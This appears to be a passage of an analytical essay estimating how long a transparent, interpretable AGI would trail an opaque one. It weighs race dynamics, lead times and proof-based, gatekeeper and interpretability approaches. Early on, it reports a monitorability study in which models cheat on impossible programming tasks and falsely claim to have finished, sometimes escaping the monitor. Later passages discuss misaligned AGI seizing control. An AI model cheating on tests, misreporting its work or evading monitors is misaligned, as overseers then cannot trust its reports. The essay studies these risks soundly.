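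The second is a running cost. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of 100. All of them received the same kind of further training, and each was tested with both brief and long reasoning. The paper found that developers who plan to run a large model with little reasoning can often run a smaller one with more reasoning instead. The smaller model is almost as capable and much easier to monitor, but it uses more computation for each answer.

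Guan and colleagues measure how easy a model is to monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases that the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it lets through. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. The researchers use situations in which they can tell whether the model behaved badly. For example, they give a model a programming task that nobody could complete honestly. If its program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and they can check whether the monitor flagged it.

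This tax would probably delay an AGI very little. The smaller model takes less computation to train than the larger one, so the penalty is mostly in cost and only slightly in performance. The evidence is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once and measured ability in mathematics, science and programming, the same subjects it used for training.

Developers also learn much less from readable reasoning than from a transparent design. They may learn that a model is about to cheat, but only if it writes down something revealing, and they don't learn what its parts are doing. In one of Guan and colleagues' tests, the tools a model needed were broken or missing, and it sometimes lied that it had finished the task. A lie like this takes no planning, and the monitor missed some of the cases. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December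 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If this continues, developers who insist on readable reasoning may have to give up more and more capability.

### From computation to years

What matters for the argument that a transparent AGI would come too late is how much time these penalties cost. Suppose that an opaque AGI becomes possible once a project can afford a certain amount of effective computation, C. "Effective" means that better algorithms count as if they were extra computation. A transparent AGI then needs k · C. If the effective computation available to a project grows by a factor of g each year, the delay follows from the same calculation as the head start from human knowledge:

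D = ln k / ln g

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate g in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, then used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much computation alone adds to capability. Multiplying the training computation by e, or about 2.7, raised a model's score by 0.168 on average. Leading models' scores also rose by 0.297 a year beyond what extra computation explained. To get that gain from computation alone, developers would have had to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

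With g = 6, the delay is about 1.3 years if k is 10, 2.6 years if it is 100, and 3.9 years if it is 1,000. A sparse model of the kind OpenAI built would therefore trail by two and a half to four years, despite its large computation penalty. At k = 2, a plausible value for a concept module like Guide Labs', the delay would be less than five months.

These figures depend heavily on g, which is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families ranged from 1 to 50. A second method, which followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, gave a central estimate of 9 and a range from 3 to 40. Both methods leave out growth in spending. If the computation each project uses also grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, g is about 25. The table shows the delay in years.

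| Penalty factor k | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 9 | g = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

If algorithms stopped improving and budgets stopped growing, g would be 1 and the transparent project would never catch up. Faster progress shortens the delay, but it also makes a rival's one-year lead a larger lead in ability.

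The formula assumes both projects have the same budget. A transparent project with a tenth of its rival's budget has to make up another factor of 10, which adds 1.3 years at g = 6. For a group like MIRI, which never had more than a tiny fraction of a leading AI company's budget, this difference could easily matter more than k.

The projects also need equal access to improvements. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, and some methods that help ordinary networks may not help transparent ones. Suppose a transparent project benefits half as much, so that its effective computation grows by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, a year instead of 6. It then needs 5.1 years instead of 2.6 to make up a factor of 100. Small projects of any kind may also benefit less from new algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient in ten years, but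 calculate that the gain could be only 20-fold for models trained with about 10^16 operations. Those gains are equivalent to factors of 2.7 and 1.35 a year.

Finally, the formula covers only computation. It assumes that the transparent design already exists when the opaque AGI appears, which MIRI's experience makes doubtful, and that people need no time to interpret the resulting model. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day explaining each of three circuits by hand, and they had chosen circuits that looked simple. If an AGI had 100,000 behaviours worth checking (an invented figure) and each took one researcher-day, 400 researchers would need about a year.

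### If the penalty changes with scale

So far k has been a constant, but nobody has measured it for anything close to an AGI. Suppose that researchers find a penalty of k₀ in models trained with C₀ operations, and that it changes with scale as

k(C) = k₀ · (C / C₀)^β

If β is zero, the penalty measured in a small experiment holds at any scale, but if β is positive, the penalty grows with scale. The delay depends on the value of k at the scale where opaque AGI arrives, so even a small β can matter. Suppose researchers measure a penalty of 100 at 10^20 operations and an opaque AGI takes 10^26 (these figures are invented). With g = 6, a β of 0.1 raises the penalty to about 400 and the delay from 2.6 to 3.3 years. A β of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 3,200 and a delay of 4.5 years, and a β of 0.5 gives 100,000 and 6.4 years. A β of −0.25 reduces the penalty to about 3 and the delay to less than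 eight months.

The evidence doesn't show which of these is realistic. An architecture's disadvantage can look tolerable in small experiments and then become severe at larger scales, as the LSTM's did against the transformer. But the LSTM was an older design that wasn't built to be readable. Guide Labs' concept module seems to add relatively less overhead as models grow, but Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10^22 operations to train, about 1,300 times fewer than 10^26.

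Equal error at predicting text may also be the wrong standard for comparing models, because Kaplan's comparisons suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing that error. A sparse model that predicts code as well as an ordinary one might gain a different amount from reinforcement learning, and its circuits might not stay small afterwards. Gao and colleagues compared their models only on predicting code and on simple choices between two continuations.

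The behaviours that matter most for safety are also much more complicated than closing a quotation. In a comment on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the forum post announcing OpenAI's results, Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. These presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Even the 6 channels in the bracket task's circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers think it would be hard to trace them without already knowing which task to look for.

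Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviours in more capable models to produce extremely large and complicated circuits, even under optimistic assumptions, and think people might need other AI systems to make sense of them. They also think capable models might do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. For those tasks k would have no finite value, because no amount of extra computation would produce a circuit that people could follow.

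## When the delay exceeds the lead

With nobody holding back its less careful rivals, a careful project can finish a transparent AGI first only if its lead is longer than the delay:

L > D

The experiments on readable language models suggest delays from a few months to several years, or longer if nobody has invented the design yet. The lead depends partly on which competitors are careless. It is longer if the company in second place is just as careful and also chooses transparency, because the leader then only has to stay ahead of the company in third place.

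### "3 months or 2 years later"

In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky expected the lead to be short. He thought that even if a handful of projects coordinated well, they could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". Another participant restated the problem as the claim that, for some N less than two, the nearest competitor is at most N years behind and aligning an AGI takes longer than N years, even for a project that could already build an unaligned one. This is the lead condition, with the time needed for alignment in place of the time needed for transparency.

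Yudkowsky guessed that DeepMind would build AGI first. Somebody else would have one about a year later, unless a foreign government immediately stole the code and ran it with more computation. If the second developer was Anthropic, it might also hold back. But within about two years the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI researchers, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing copies from one another.

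In this scenario, anyone who has the system can make it more powerful by adding computation, but for a long time nobody has aligned it well enough to do so safely. Survival therefore depends on everyone who has a copy refraining. If ten parties had copies and each independently had a 90% chance of refraining (an invented figure), the chance that all ten would refrain would be only about 35%.

Leaks or theft could wipe out any lead. Yudkowsky thought that if 150 employees knew a company's ideas, some would talk about them over a beer, and that anyone with system administrator access could copy the code. In a scenario he imagined, Chinese, Russian and French intelligence each steal a copy. China and Russia sensibly decide not to run it, but France passes it to three French companies.

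He also thought researchers were shortening the lead by publishing. They earn status and higher salaries by announcing a result, and more by releasing the paper, the code and the finished model. Each of these makes it easier for others to catch up. If a company became secretive only in the last months, when its system was obviously going to become AGI, its rivals would already have almost everything they needed and could finish in about three more months. He wanted DeepMind to let its researchers keep results secret, even from most of their colleagues, without harming their careers.

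A participant objected that nobody wants an unaligned AGI. Yudkowsky replied that many developers would be eager to build one because they would expect it to be exciting or profitable, not to destroy the world. He was more hopeful about the developers in the lead, since some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to him to prefer coordination. He also thought an extra year was worth having even if the world ended afterwards.

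### Half as long again

Yudkowsky had estimated the other side of the condition in 2017. He compared two projects with the same ideas about AGI and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but is careful enough to keep its chance of producing an aligned AI above 25%. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project takes T years, then

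D ≥ the smaller of T/2 and 2 years

If the careless project took one year, the careful one would be at least six months behind. If the careless project took four years or more, the careful one would be at least two years behind, and two years is the longest lead Yudkowsky mentioned in 2021.

Most of his supporting examples came from engineering. Engineers do a lot of extra checking on a space probe because nobody can repair it after launch. Rockets would be far cheaper if it didn't matter whether they exploded. NASA has written almost bug-free software at 100 times the usual cost per line, and the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, had to keep it smaller than comparable Linux projects and carefully approve each part. Surgeons could work much faster if they were operating on large plants and it were acceptable to kill one in ten.

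Several of these examples are about money more than time. A project that can hire more people or buy more computers may be able to spend 100 times as much without taking 100 times as long. The examples also compare careful and careless ways of building roughly the same thing. A transparent AGI might have to be a different kind of machine from its opaque rival, and then these examples would understate the delay.

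Only some of the extra work on Yudkowsky's list concerns transparency. The careful project has to build parts for inspecting the system, perhaps including a separate AI, trained on different data, that looks for problems in the first. Its developers can't simply use an enormous neural network for a component they must be able to trust. Before the AGI acts, they ask it what it expects to happen, and they slow it down so that other programmers can examine its thoughts during the conversation. When something unexpected happens, they stop until they understand it instead of trying patches until the system runs again. Teaching the system human values and not renting Amazon's computers are also on the list, but these would take time whether or not the system was transparent.

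Transparency might save some time too. Yudkowsky observed that the Romans, who didn't know exactly how strong a bridge had to be, built some that have lasted two thousand years. Developers who don't know which part of an AGI will fail must strengthen all of them. If they understood the parts, they could concentrate on the weak ones.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple game to model how much safety competing developers will choose when speed matters so much. Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. The AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

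A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers another team's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own, and that all the teams choose the same s. Each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it, so it gains ε·s·e/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

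s = µ / (e·n)

If this exceeds 1, they choose complete safety. With µ = 1, the formulas for this case and for better-informed teams give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everybody's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

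More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, as expected. More surprisingly, so does knowing the teams' abilities. A team that doesn't know its position chooses a middling level of safety. But a team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning without taking big risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its own safety. When enmity is low, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's ability than for each to know only its own.

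The case in which everybody's ability is known is the closest to the lead condition. If the best team is ahead of the second by Δ, it chooses

s = Δ / e

or complete safety if this is more than 1. At e = 1, the second team gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it will undercut the leader whenever it can do so with any safety left. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its safety down to Δ, so that the second team would have to go below zero to overtake it. A lead of 0.2 therefore buys a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

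Complete safety reduces a team's speed by one unit in this model, so µ measures how much the teams differ in ability relative to that slowdown. Doubling µ to 2, with two teams and e = 1, lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42% when everyone's ability is known. Halving the slowdown has the same effect, so the race is safer when developers gain less by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

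The model assumes premise 4, since the first AI decides everything and only the winner's safety counts. It also assumes that the teams know how dangerous their shortcuts are. The developers Yudkowsky worried about don't expect a disaster, so they would choose even less safety than the formulas predict. On the other hand, real teams can sometimes make agreements, which the model doesn't allow.

### How far ahead the leaders are

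The leading companies are now roughly tied. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A month earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, and a Google model tied with Anthropic's second-best model (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

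Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead amounts to about seven weeks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a two-point lead for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 was three points ahead on software engineering alone.

Another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, shows much the same. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November that first place had "changed hands again this week", from Google to Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the top models all tie.

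The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download, is longer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

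Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for leading Chinese models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten on those with private ones. Some open models may therefore be better at well-known tests than at unfamiliar work.

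All of these gaps are much shorter than two years, but the home hobbyists in Yudkowsky's scenario would have trouble running the best open models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that one recommended setup uses at least 64 AI processors. Models that fit on a single processor are much further behind. But a company or an intelligence agency could easily get the hardware.

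These figures only approximate L. They compare released models, and a company may be further ahead with its unreleased ones. They also group developers by whether they publish their weights, not by how careful they are. If even one of the companies tied for first is careless, L is a few weeks at most. If all of them are careful, L might be three to six months, after which anyone with enough hardware could run an equally capable model.

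### What three months can buy

OpenAI reported a penalty factor of at least 100 for its sparse models. If effective computation grows sixfold a year, a factor of 100 delays the transparent AGI by 2.6 years. A developer that started with a three-month lead would then produce it more than two years after a rival's opaque AGI.

The same calculation can run the other way. Over a lead of L years, effective computation grows by a factor of g^L, so the lead covers the delay only if

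g^L > k

The table shows the largest penalty factor that each lead can cover.

| Lead | g = 6 | g = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 5 |
| 1 year | 6 | 25 |
| 2 years | 36 | 625 |

At present leads, a transparent design could win only if it were almost as efficient as an opaque one. A penalty of 2, which is plausible for Guide Labs' concept module, would require a lead of nearly five months at g = 6, but that module leaves most of the network unreadable. Even a two-year lead, the long end of Yudkowsky's range, would not cover a penalty of 100 unless progress was much faster than sixfold a year.

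METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that number very uncertain.

If every developer progresses twice as fast, the delay in the example falls from 2.6 years to 1.3, but a rival equally far behind in ability catches up in six or seven weeks instead of three months. The transparent project still loses, by a little over a year instead of more than two.

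Some of the work may not speed up. Suppose people need a year to interpret the finished system, however fast the computers get. The total delay then falls only from 3.6 years to 2.3 while the lead still halves, so the lead covers about 5% of the delay instead of about 7%.

The careful project does much better if it alone speeds up. If it starts three months ahead and makes two years' progress in one year, while its rival makes one year's progress, it ends the year 15 months ahead. If its AI systems speed up work on the transparent design just as much, the delay is 15.4 months, so the transparent AGI would be finished only about two weeks after the rival's.

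There is little sign of such a divergence in the public scores. Anthropic's competitors have kept up, and open models are fewer months behind than they were. But a gap that is shorter in time can be larger in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the model was fewer months behind than its predecessors had been, "but the months are denser now". Epoch AI's figures fit this. The average gap it measured was four months, or 8 points, and a gain of 8 points would have taken about seven months at the long-run rate of 14 points a year.

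Secrecy may also help the leader stay ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Chan and Huamani report that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap". This secrecy is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from DeepMind in 2021, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how large the lead is.

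### Whether the first AGI decides the outcome

A three-month lead can be trivial or decisive, depending on how fast AI improves after the first AGI. In a gradual takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it over years or decades, and competitors keep up. In a sudden takeoff, this takes months or less, typically because AI systems do the research that produces their successors. If the first AGI makes its owner's research ten times faster, the owner makes two and a half years of progress at the old rate during a three-month lead. At g = 6, that multiplies effective computation by 88 instead of 1.6.

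Whether a speed-up turns into a sudden takeoff depends on how long progress keeps accelerating. If each year's worth of progress took half as long as the one before, the first would take a year, the next six months, then three months, and all further progress would fit into less than two years. Something would eventually stop this, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that take a fixed time to run. If it stopped after one halving, AI would advance twice as fast, and a developer three months behind would still be a serious competitor.

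Mowshowitz thinks the sudden version may be close. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without needing people, less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computation or data for the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR wasn't confident in this conclusion. McCandlish summed up by saying that AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

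So far, being first has not been decisive. The top models keep overtaking one another, and none of the six that Hong tested on real tasks at Epoch AI met the organisation's standard for employees. One would expect this early in a gradual takeoff, but also shortly before a sudden one, so it is only weak evidence against premise 4.

In Yudkowsky's 2021 scenario, DeepMind builds the first AGI and holds back, and perhaps the next developer does too, but disaster comes when somebody less careful gets the technology and makes it more powerful. A careful project that comes first therefore only gains time, unless its AGI can stop later projects. Yudkowsky thought an AGI powerful enough to do that would be too hard to align in the two years available. To end the danger, a transparent AGI would have to be ready before the first careless developer builds one, and it would also have to be very capable.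 A large penalty factor makes both harder.

A transparent AGI that came second could not help if a misaligned system had already taken control. If a company or government had used an opaque AGI to gain a decisive advantage, a transparent one would help only if the winner wanted it. But if power was still spread out and people still controlled their AI systems, they could move important work to the transparent system once it was ready, accepting that it was less capable. With a constant penalty of 100 and g = 6, it would stay 2.6 years behind the best opaque systems for as long as both kept improving at that rate. That lag might be acceptable for running a power station, but much less so for an army whose enemy used the newest opaque model.

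A short lead can be useful even when it isn't decisive. In December 2026, several American agencies and a group of large technology companies responded to new advances in breaking encryption by urging a rapid move to methods that resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz, discussing the news in *AI #197*, argues that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Defenders can use a lead of a few months to replace vulnerable software before everyone has a model that can attack it, but replacing the whole approach to building AI takes much longer.

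A leader also has to be willing to use its lead for safety. In the racing model it always uses some, but the amount depends on how close the second team is and how much the teams dislike each other. Yudkowsky feared that developers who expected an arms race would push ahead too early. Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and the company has since taken some steps on its own, but METR found that during the same months it was developing AI twice as fast as before.

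Even a willing leader would have trouble using a short lead to build a transparent AGI. D is the delay if work on the transparent and opaque designs starts at the same time. A company that trains an opaque AGI first and then finds that it is three months ahead has time for more tests, better monitoring and tighter security, but not for a new design. To use its lead for a transparent AGI, it would have to commit money and researchers years in advance, before it knew whether it would have a lead.

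## Ways to make the transparent route cheaper

The readable language models built so far are either far too expensive to win a close race or only partly readable. Some researchers therefore want to make only some aspects of a system transparent, such as the limits on its behaviour or the steps of its reasoning. Others hope that AI will do the expensive design work. Each approach can replace the original expense with a different burden.

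### Proving limits on behaviour

In the September 2021 chat, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro was much more hopeful than Yudkowsky, mainly because of mathematical proof. Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check, because a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by an allowed rule. A 500-line program could quickly check all 38,000 theorems in Metamath, a library of formal mathematics that covers roughly an undergraduate degree. An early AI prover could already prove 56% of these theorems.

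Omohundro wanted developers to define limits that rule out dangerous behaviour and still allow useful work. AI systems would search for proofs that a program stays within the limits, and computers would run only programs that have a valid proof. Developers would start with very strict limits and relax them only when confident that it was safe.

He also thought that rigour required little extra computation. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with guaranteed bounds and which MIRI had used as an illustration in 2018, typically takes about twice as much computation as ordinary arithmetic. A penalty that small would delay a transparent AGI by only a few months.

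Yudkowsky's objection to such a theorem was "What the heck would it say?" Interval arithmetic can guarantee that a network's output lies between 0.71 and 0.73, but the calculation doesn't refer to people, so it can't show whether acting on the output would kill someone. The danger doesn't come from rounding errors, and Yudkowsky asked how anyone would get from error bounds on inscrutable numbers to a statement about what a mind is trying to do.

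Omohundro answered that people ultimately need to constrain behaviour. To prove that a robot butler will never leave the house, developers need a formal description of the robot's location, the property boundary, the hardware and the program. Engineers already make less careful versions of these. He was less sure how to constrain language, and mentioned that a Facebook system had just labelled a video with a racist term.

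This covers the butler's movements but not most of what an AGI would do. Yudkowsky thought the gap would remain even if machine learning changed completely and AI systems stored their knowledge in a much tidier form. The concepts they learned would have no comments explaining them and wouldn't exactly match human concepts or reality. A theorem about whatever the system represents as a "person" protects people only as far as that representation is right.

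Two years later, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed using neural networks to learn but not to act. Networks are useful for learning because gradient descent guides them, whereas a search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. The paper argued that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary software could run it just as fast. AI would rewrite what the network had learned as conventional code, with a proof that the code meets its specification. The network could stay opaque because nobody would deploy it.

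If they are right, the finished system would have no performance penalty. But their evidence was thin. They cited work in which older methods beat neural networks at basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation (estimating values between known data points), which is far from showing that those methods could replace a language model. OpenAI's sparse models suggest that making a language model readable can take much more compute, though those models are still neural networks, not conventional programs.

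Tegmark and Omohundro considered asking an AI to write down its own knowledge as code, as a physicist does with the laws of motion. They conceded that this might require AGI, by which time, according to some researchers, it would be too late. Their alternative, having a second AI examine the first one's network, depends on progress in interpretability. They also wanted every provider of powerful hardware to make it reject unproven code, because otherwise a rival could skip the proof.

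### A gatekeeper for an opaque AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) proposes putting the transparent parts of the system outside the AI, so that the AI itself can remain uninterpretable. A world model describes what would happen if the AI took a given action, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI's output against both.

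Suppose an opaque planner proposes driving a warehouse robot at one metre a second (all the figures are invented). The world model includes a nearby person who may walk in any direction at up to two metres a second. The specification requires a gap of at least one metre, and the verifier checks the next two seconds. In that time the robot and the person can get at most six metres closer. If they start eight metres apart, the gap can't fall below two metres, so the plan passes. If they start six metres apart, the verifier rejects the plan, even if the person is walking away.

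Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an AGI. They suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and checking the plan against all of them, so nobody has to predict where a person will go. The drawback is that a robot checked this way will often stop when a rival without a gatekeeper would keep going.

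The main reason to expect savings is that a model of the world can be simpler than a good way of acting in it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are far simpler than the skill needed to play well. They admit that whether this holds in a given domain is an empirical question. Developers would also need to do much of the work only once. They have to repeat thorough testing for every new AI system, but they could reuse a specification and a verification method, so checking the next system would take much less effort.

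The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If each step has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of finishing without an error is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. Developers can limit this loss of reliability by approving a short stretch of actions at a time and switching to a simple backup controller if the next stretch fails the check.

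Critics doubt that the world model could be good enough. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* recommends extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. One of Dickson's examples, quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is the Perseverance mission to Mars, where the guarantee covered only whether the onboard software would run as designed, not whether the craft would land safely. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds complains that the framework merely moves the problem, because developers have to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer them to study the threats directly.

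*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be reliable without being exact. A prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. A monitor can also compare predictions with what happens and hand control to the backup when they differ.

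This reply is convincing for robots and power grids but much less so for an AI that talks to people. People can only walk so fast, but they might do almost anything after reading a message, so a verifier that allowed for every possible reaction would have to reject nearly everything. The specification is also a problem, because much of an AGI's output would be advice. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a piece of advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases.

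### What became of Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple had a chance to put the framework into practice at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. In 2024, ARIA set out to demonstrate useful AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical areas through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The agency hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

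By late 2025, ARIA had cancelled its plan to spend £18 million on a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected, and that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear in ordinary AI by default. The agency put more effort into tools for writing and checking formal models instead.

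In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and concentrates on making society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, fast progress also disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA now funds teams that use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs, while another team attacks the results. The programme is due to end in 2027.

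Dalrymple has since moved to an advisory role. In January 2026 he said that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time "given the economic pressure", as Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports. He thought the next best option was to control and mitigate the harm. Like Soares in 2020, he judged that time would run out, not that the method was impossible. But this programme had far more money than MIRI's search for new foundations, and it didn't require anyone to understand the AI.

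### Reasoning in human-sized steps

Developers might not need proofs if an AI reasoned only in ways that people could follow. The AI research lab Conjecture calls its version of this cognitive emulation. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* describes it as an architecture that limits what a system can do and makes it reason in ways that people can understand and control. A successful system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess".

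The steps of the reasoning and the way they fit together have to be transparent. In a loose version of the idea, the component that carries out a single step could stay opaque, provided the step was small enough for a person to check. The company Elicit has built a research assistant on a related principle. It divides a research task into steps modelled on how scientists conduct systematic reviews, and tries to keep each step small and self-contained.

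A system limited to human reasoning would still be at a disadvantage because it would be less capable. A chess program restricted to human reasons would have to give up the massive search that Deep Blue used to win its match. It might still play very well, but people build chess programs to win. Similarly, a cognitive emulation would have to avoid any effective method of reasoning that people couldn't follow, while its opaque rivals could use them.

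A participant in the 2021 chat proposed something similar, an AI restricted to well-defined problems. People would endorse an action only if they understood why it was good. The participant admitted that this wouldn't work for a superintelligence but hoped it would give people more time. Yudkowsky replied that an AI weak enough for people to check this way would be too weak to save the world.

Another participant suggested developing powerful technology "the hard way", as people would without AI, and then automating every step that developers knew how to check. Yudkowsky expected that a rival who had stolen the code for an easier method would end the world first. He estimated that the careful approach would still need the equivalent of another 50 years of ordinary research. He also objected to training a fast network to reproduce the results of slow, checked reasoning, because gradient descent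 doesn't copy perfectly. The fast network would also be opaque, so developers would have to choose between speed and transparency.

The objection about weakness depends on premise 4, that the first opaque AGI would be catastrophic or settle the outcome. If people keep control and power stays spread out, a bounded system doesn't have to stop anyone, only be useful enough for customers to buy it, as Elicit's is meant to be.

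None of the leading models at the end of 2026 is a cognitive emulation. Their reasoning in words before answering looks similar, but nothing limits them to steps a person would take. They also rely less and less on visible reasoning, so the mainstream seems to be moving away from Conjecture's goal.

### Training first and reading afterwards

Interpretability leaves training alone, so the system costs nothing extra until it exists.

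Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, was one of the first people to attempt this systematically. In 2021, Yudkowsky predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". He expected that researchers facing a dangerous AGI would have an interesting picture of a pattern in layer 47 but would not know whether the system was plotting to kill them. He still considered Olah exceptional for doing work that could lead to anything important.

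Most single neurons respond to many unrelated things, but over the next few years researchers learned to find combinations of neurons that correspond to single concepts, or features, such as hesitation. Amodei reported in 2025 that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Anthropic could also trace some chains of reasoning. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas first activates "Texas" and then uses it to reach "Austin".

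Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts; 30 million would be 3% of that. Labeling a billion features at a minute each would take one person more than 8,000 years of full-time work, so Anthropic uses an AI system to label features. Developers also may not need a complete list. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

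Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bet that a more complete scan, one that could diagnose even very advanced AI, would take five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own forecasts, the scan could come three to nine years after the systems for which it is most needed. He hoped export controls would gain one or two years, which is less than even the shortest of these gaps. However, he pointed out that every advance helps, so an unfinished scan would still be worth having.

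Research on small models continued to improve in 2026. Beckmann and colleagues partially repaired a route planner, which is close to the diagnosis and treatment that Amodei has in mind. But they could compare the planner's map with the real map of Manhattan, and nobody has an equivalent reference for what an honest frontier model should contain.

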